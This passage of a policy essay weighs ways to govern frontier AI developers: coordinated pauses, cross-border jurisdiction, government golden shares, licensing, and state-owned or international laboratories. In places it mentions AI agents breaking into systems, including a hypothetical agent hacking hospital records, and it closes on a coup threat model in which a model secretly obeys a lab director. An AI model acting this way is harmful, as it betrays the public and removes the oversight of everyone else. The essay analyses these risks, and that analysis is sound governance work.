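Suppose Osprey's committee holds the model back for three months, and a rival releases an equally capable one after seven weeks. The developer has lost customers, and the public has gained only seven weeks. Foreign and free models arrive a little later. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones. These gaps are for general ability, and the gap in a particular skill such as hacking could be longer or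 shorter.

A seven-week delay can be useful. If the developer reports the software flaws that Osprey found, the owners of the affected software can fix many of them before anyone else has a model that can find them. A pause also prevents accidents at the company that pauses, whatever its rivals do, and most of the known break-ins of 2026 came from developers' own tests. The argument that restraint is pointless rests on the false assumption that rivals' pace is fixed. Rivals learn from leaders by copying published methods and training on the outputs of released models, so a leader that slows down probably slows some of them too.

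But the argument is strong enough to influence boards. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's registration statement, the company will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally, while the rest of its plan for pacing development depends on the whole industry. The usual proposal is therefore that each company promises to stop if the others do. Competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's permission. They would also need auditors to check whether the others had stopped. This would be a new job for auditors, and perhaps the one developers would be most willing to pay for.

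Epoch also finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. An American law could therefore hold back frontier development for some months, which the board of a single American developer cannot do.

### One company in several countries

A statute binds a public body because the same courts can reach all of its staff, buildings and money. OpenAI's operations are spread across several jurisdictions. The company is incorporated in Delaware and run from San Francisco, and its users in most of Europe contract with an Irish subsidiary. In May 2025 it announced a large computing campus in Abu Dhabi with several partners.

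If an agent running in Abu Dhabi broke into a hospital's records in Sydney, Australia would have the victims and the strongest reason to act, but its parliament couldn't easily compel a witness in San Francisco. The United Arab Emirates could send inspectors into the data centre, but it has invested heavily in attracting the business. The European Commission could demand access to the model if the company sold it in Europe, but its concern is with risks there. California's attorney general could sue, but would have to gather evidence from three continents.

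The US government may have the most useful power, because it licenses exports of advanced chips to the Emirates and can attach conditions. It uses those licences mainly to keep chips away from China, so using them to protect patients in Sydney would be new.

Some proposals aim to close these gaps. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to be able to report their location, so officials would at least know where large training runs could take place. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international body that certifies countries instead of companies. A country would be certified if it enforced agreed minimum rules, and members would refuse to trade in AI products or chips with countries that failed. Aviation is regulated in roughly this way. The international body would not have to inspect every developer,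 but the United States, the country that matters most, could stay out without losing much.

### Special shares and licences

Some people want to combine private and public control because both have gaps. The lightest combination is a golden share, which gives a government a veto over a few specified decisions without ownership of the company. Britain holds such shares in the defence manufacturers BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce. The United States obtained one in US Steel in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. The US share covers decisions such as moving the headquarters or cutting promised investment.

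A special share in a frontier developer could require the company to get the government's consent before deleting its mission, moving model weights abroad or beginning training beyond a stated danger level. Investors could not vote the share away, and its holder, unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, would not sit on the company's board. But officials will use a veto for whatever matters to them. In September 2025 the US government reportedly used its rights over US Steel to keep an Illinois plant open, which protected jobs and had nothing to do with safety. Chinese state bodies hold 1% stakes, with a board seat, in subsidiaries of technology companies including ByteDance, and critics see these stakes as a means of controlling what people read.

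Military pressure is a more serious worry. In February 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. If the department had held a veto over the company's major decisions, it would have had another way to press its demand.

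Licensing avoids tying the government to one company. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put their most advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Because the rule would bind every American developer, a careful developer would not lose customers to less careful American competitors.

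The Department of Energy is an odd choice because it also runs the Genesis Mission, a programme begun in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. It would therefore be judging the safety of a technology it promotes, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power. A licence for deployment would also not cover training or internal tests. If testing takes six months, developers will either fall behind foreign rivals or persuade Congress to make the tests trivial. Large companies can bear the cost of a licence more easily than small ones, so licensing could entrench the few developers that exist now.

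Licensing seems a better starting point than a special share, which depends too much on who is in office, provided that the agency granting the licences has no interest in promoting AI and can set conditions on training.

### Laboratories in public hands

The US government owns the sites and equipment of its nuclear weapons laboratories and sets their programme, but contractors run them. The contractor employs the staff and earns a fee that depends partly on its performance. In 2014 a drum of nuclear waste that Los Alamos had packed wrongly burst in an underground store in New Mexico. The Department of Energy cut the contractor's fee for the year by about 90% and later put the contract out to competition.

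An AI version of the contractor-run weapons laboratory would have the state own the chips and the weights, while a company supplied the researchers. The company would need the state's consent to start a training run. When a weapons laboratory changes contractor, most of its employees stay and work for the new one, so the state can replace the management without losing everything, as OpenAI's directors feared they would in 2023. However, AI researchers have better-paid alternatives than weapons physicists do, and some would leave.

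Ownership also makes the state a poor judge of its own risks, as it was at the weapons plants before Congress gave them an outside safety board. Secrecy makes this worse, because a government that regarded a model as a military asset could classify its test results, and journalists and most legislators would not learn that a safeguard had failed. Researchers who now write open letters could then be prosecuted for writing them.

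An international laboratory would answer to several governments, so no single army could direct it. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a European-led laboratory with a budget of €30–35 billion over its first three years. That is about half of what Anthropic owes for computing in a single year. The laboratory might do valuable safety research, but it would struggle to build the leading models and would have no authority over the companies that do.

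CERN is also an awkward precedent. Its duty to publish results suits physics, but publishing the weights of an AI model capable of attacking hospitals would be dangerous. Its rule of one vote per country may also deter the United States, which already leads in AI. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) look instead to the satellite consortium founded in 1964, in which votes depended on investment and the American member began with about 61%. The United States might join a similar body, where smaller members would get information and some influence but could not outvote it.

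To stop a race, an international laboratory would have to replace the private developers, and governments would have to forbid large training runs elsewhere. This would remove the competition that discourages restraint, but it would also put the world's most capable AI under one management. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and that sufficiently advanced AI could do their work instead. Rival developers make that harder because each can expose or resist the others. If a single laboratory's director installed a model that secretly obeyed him, only his own staff and any auditors he had let in would be in a position to notice.
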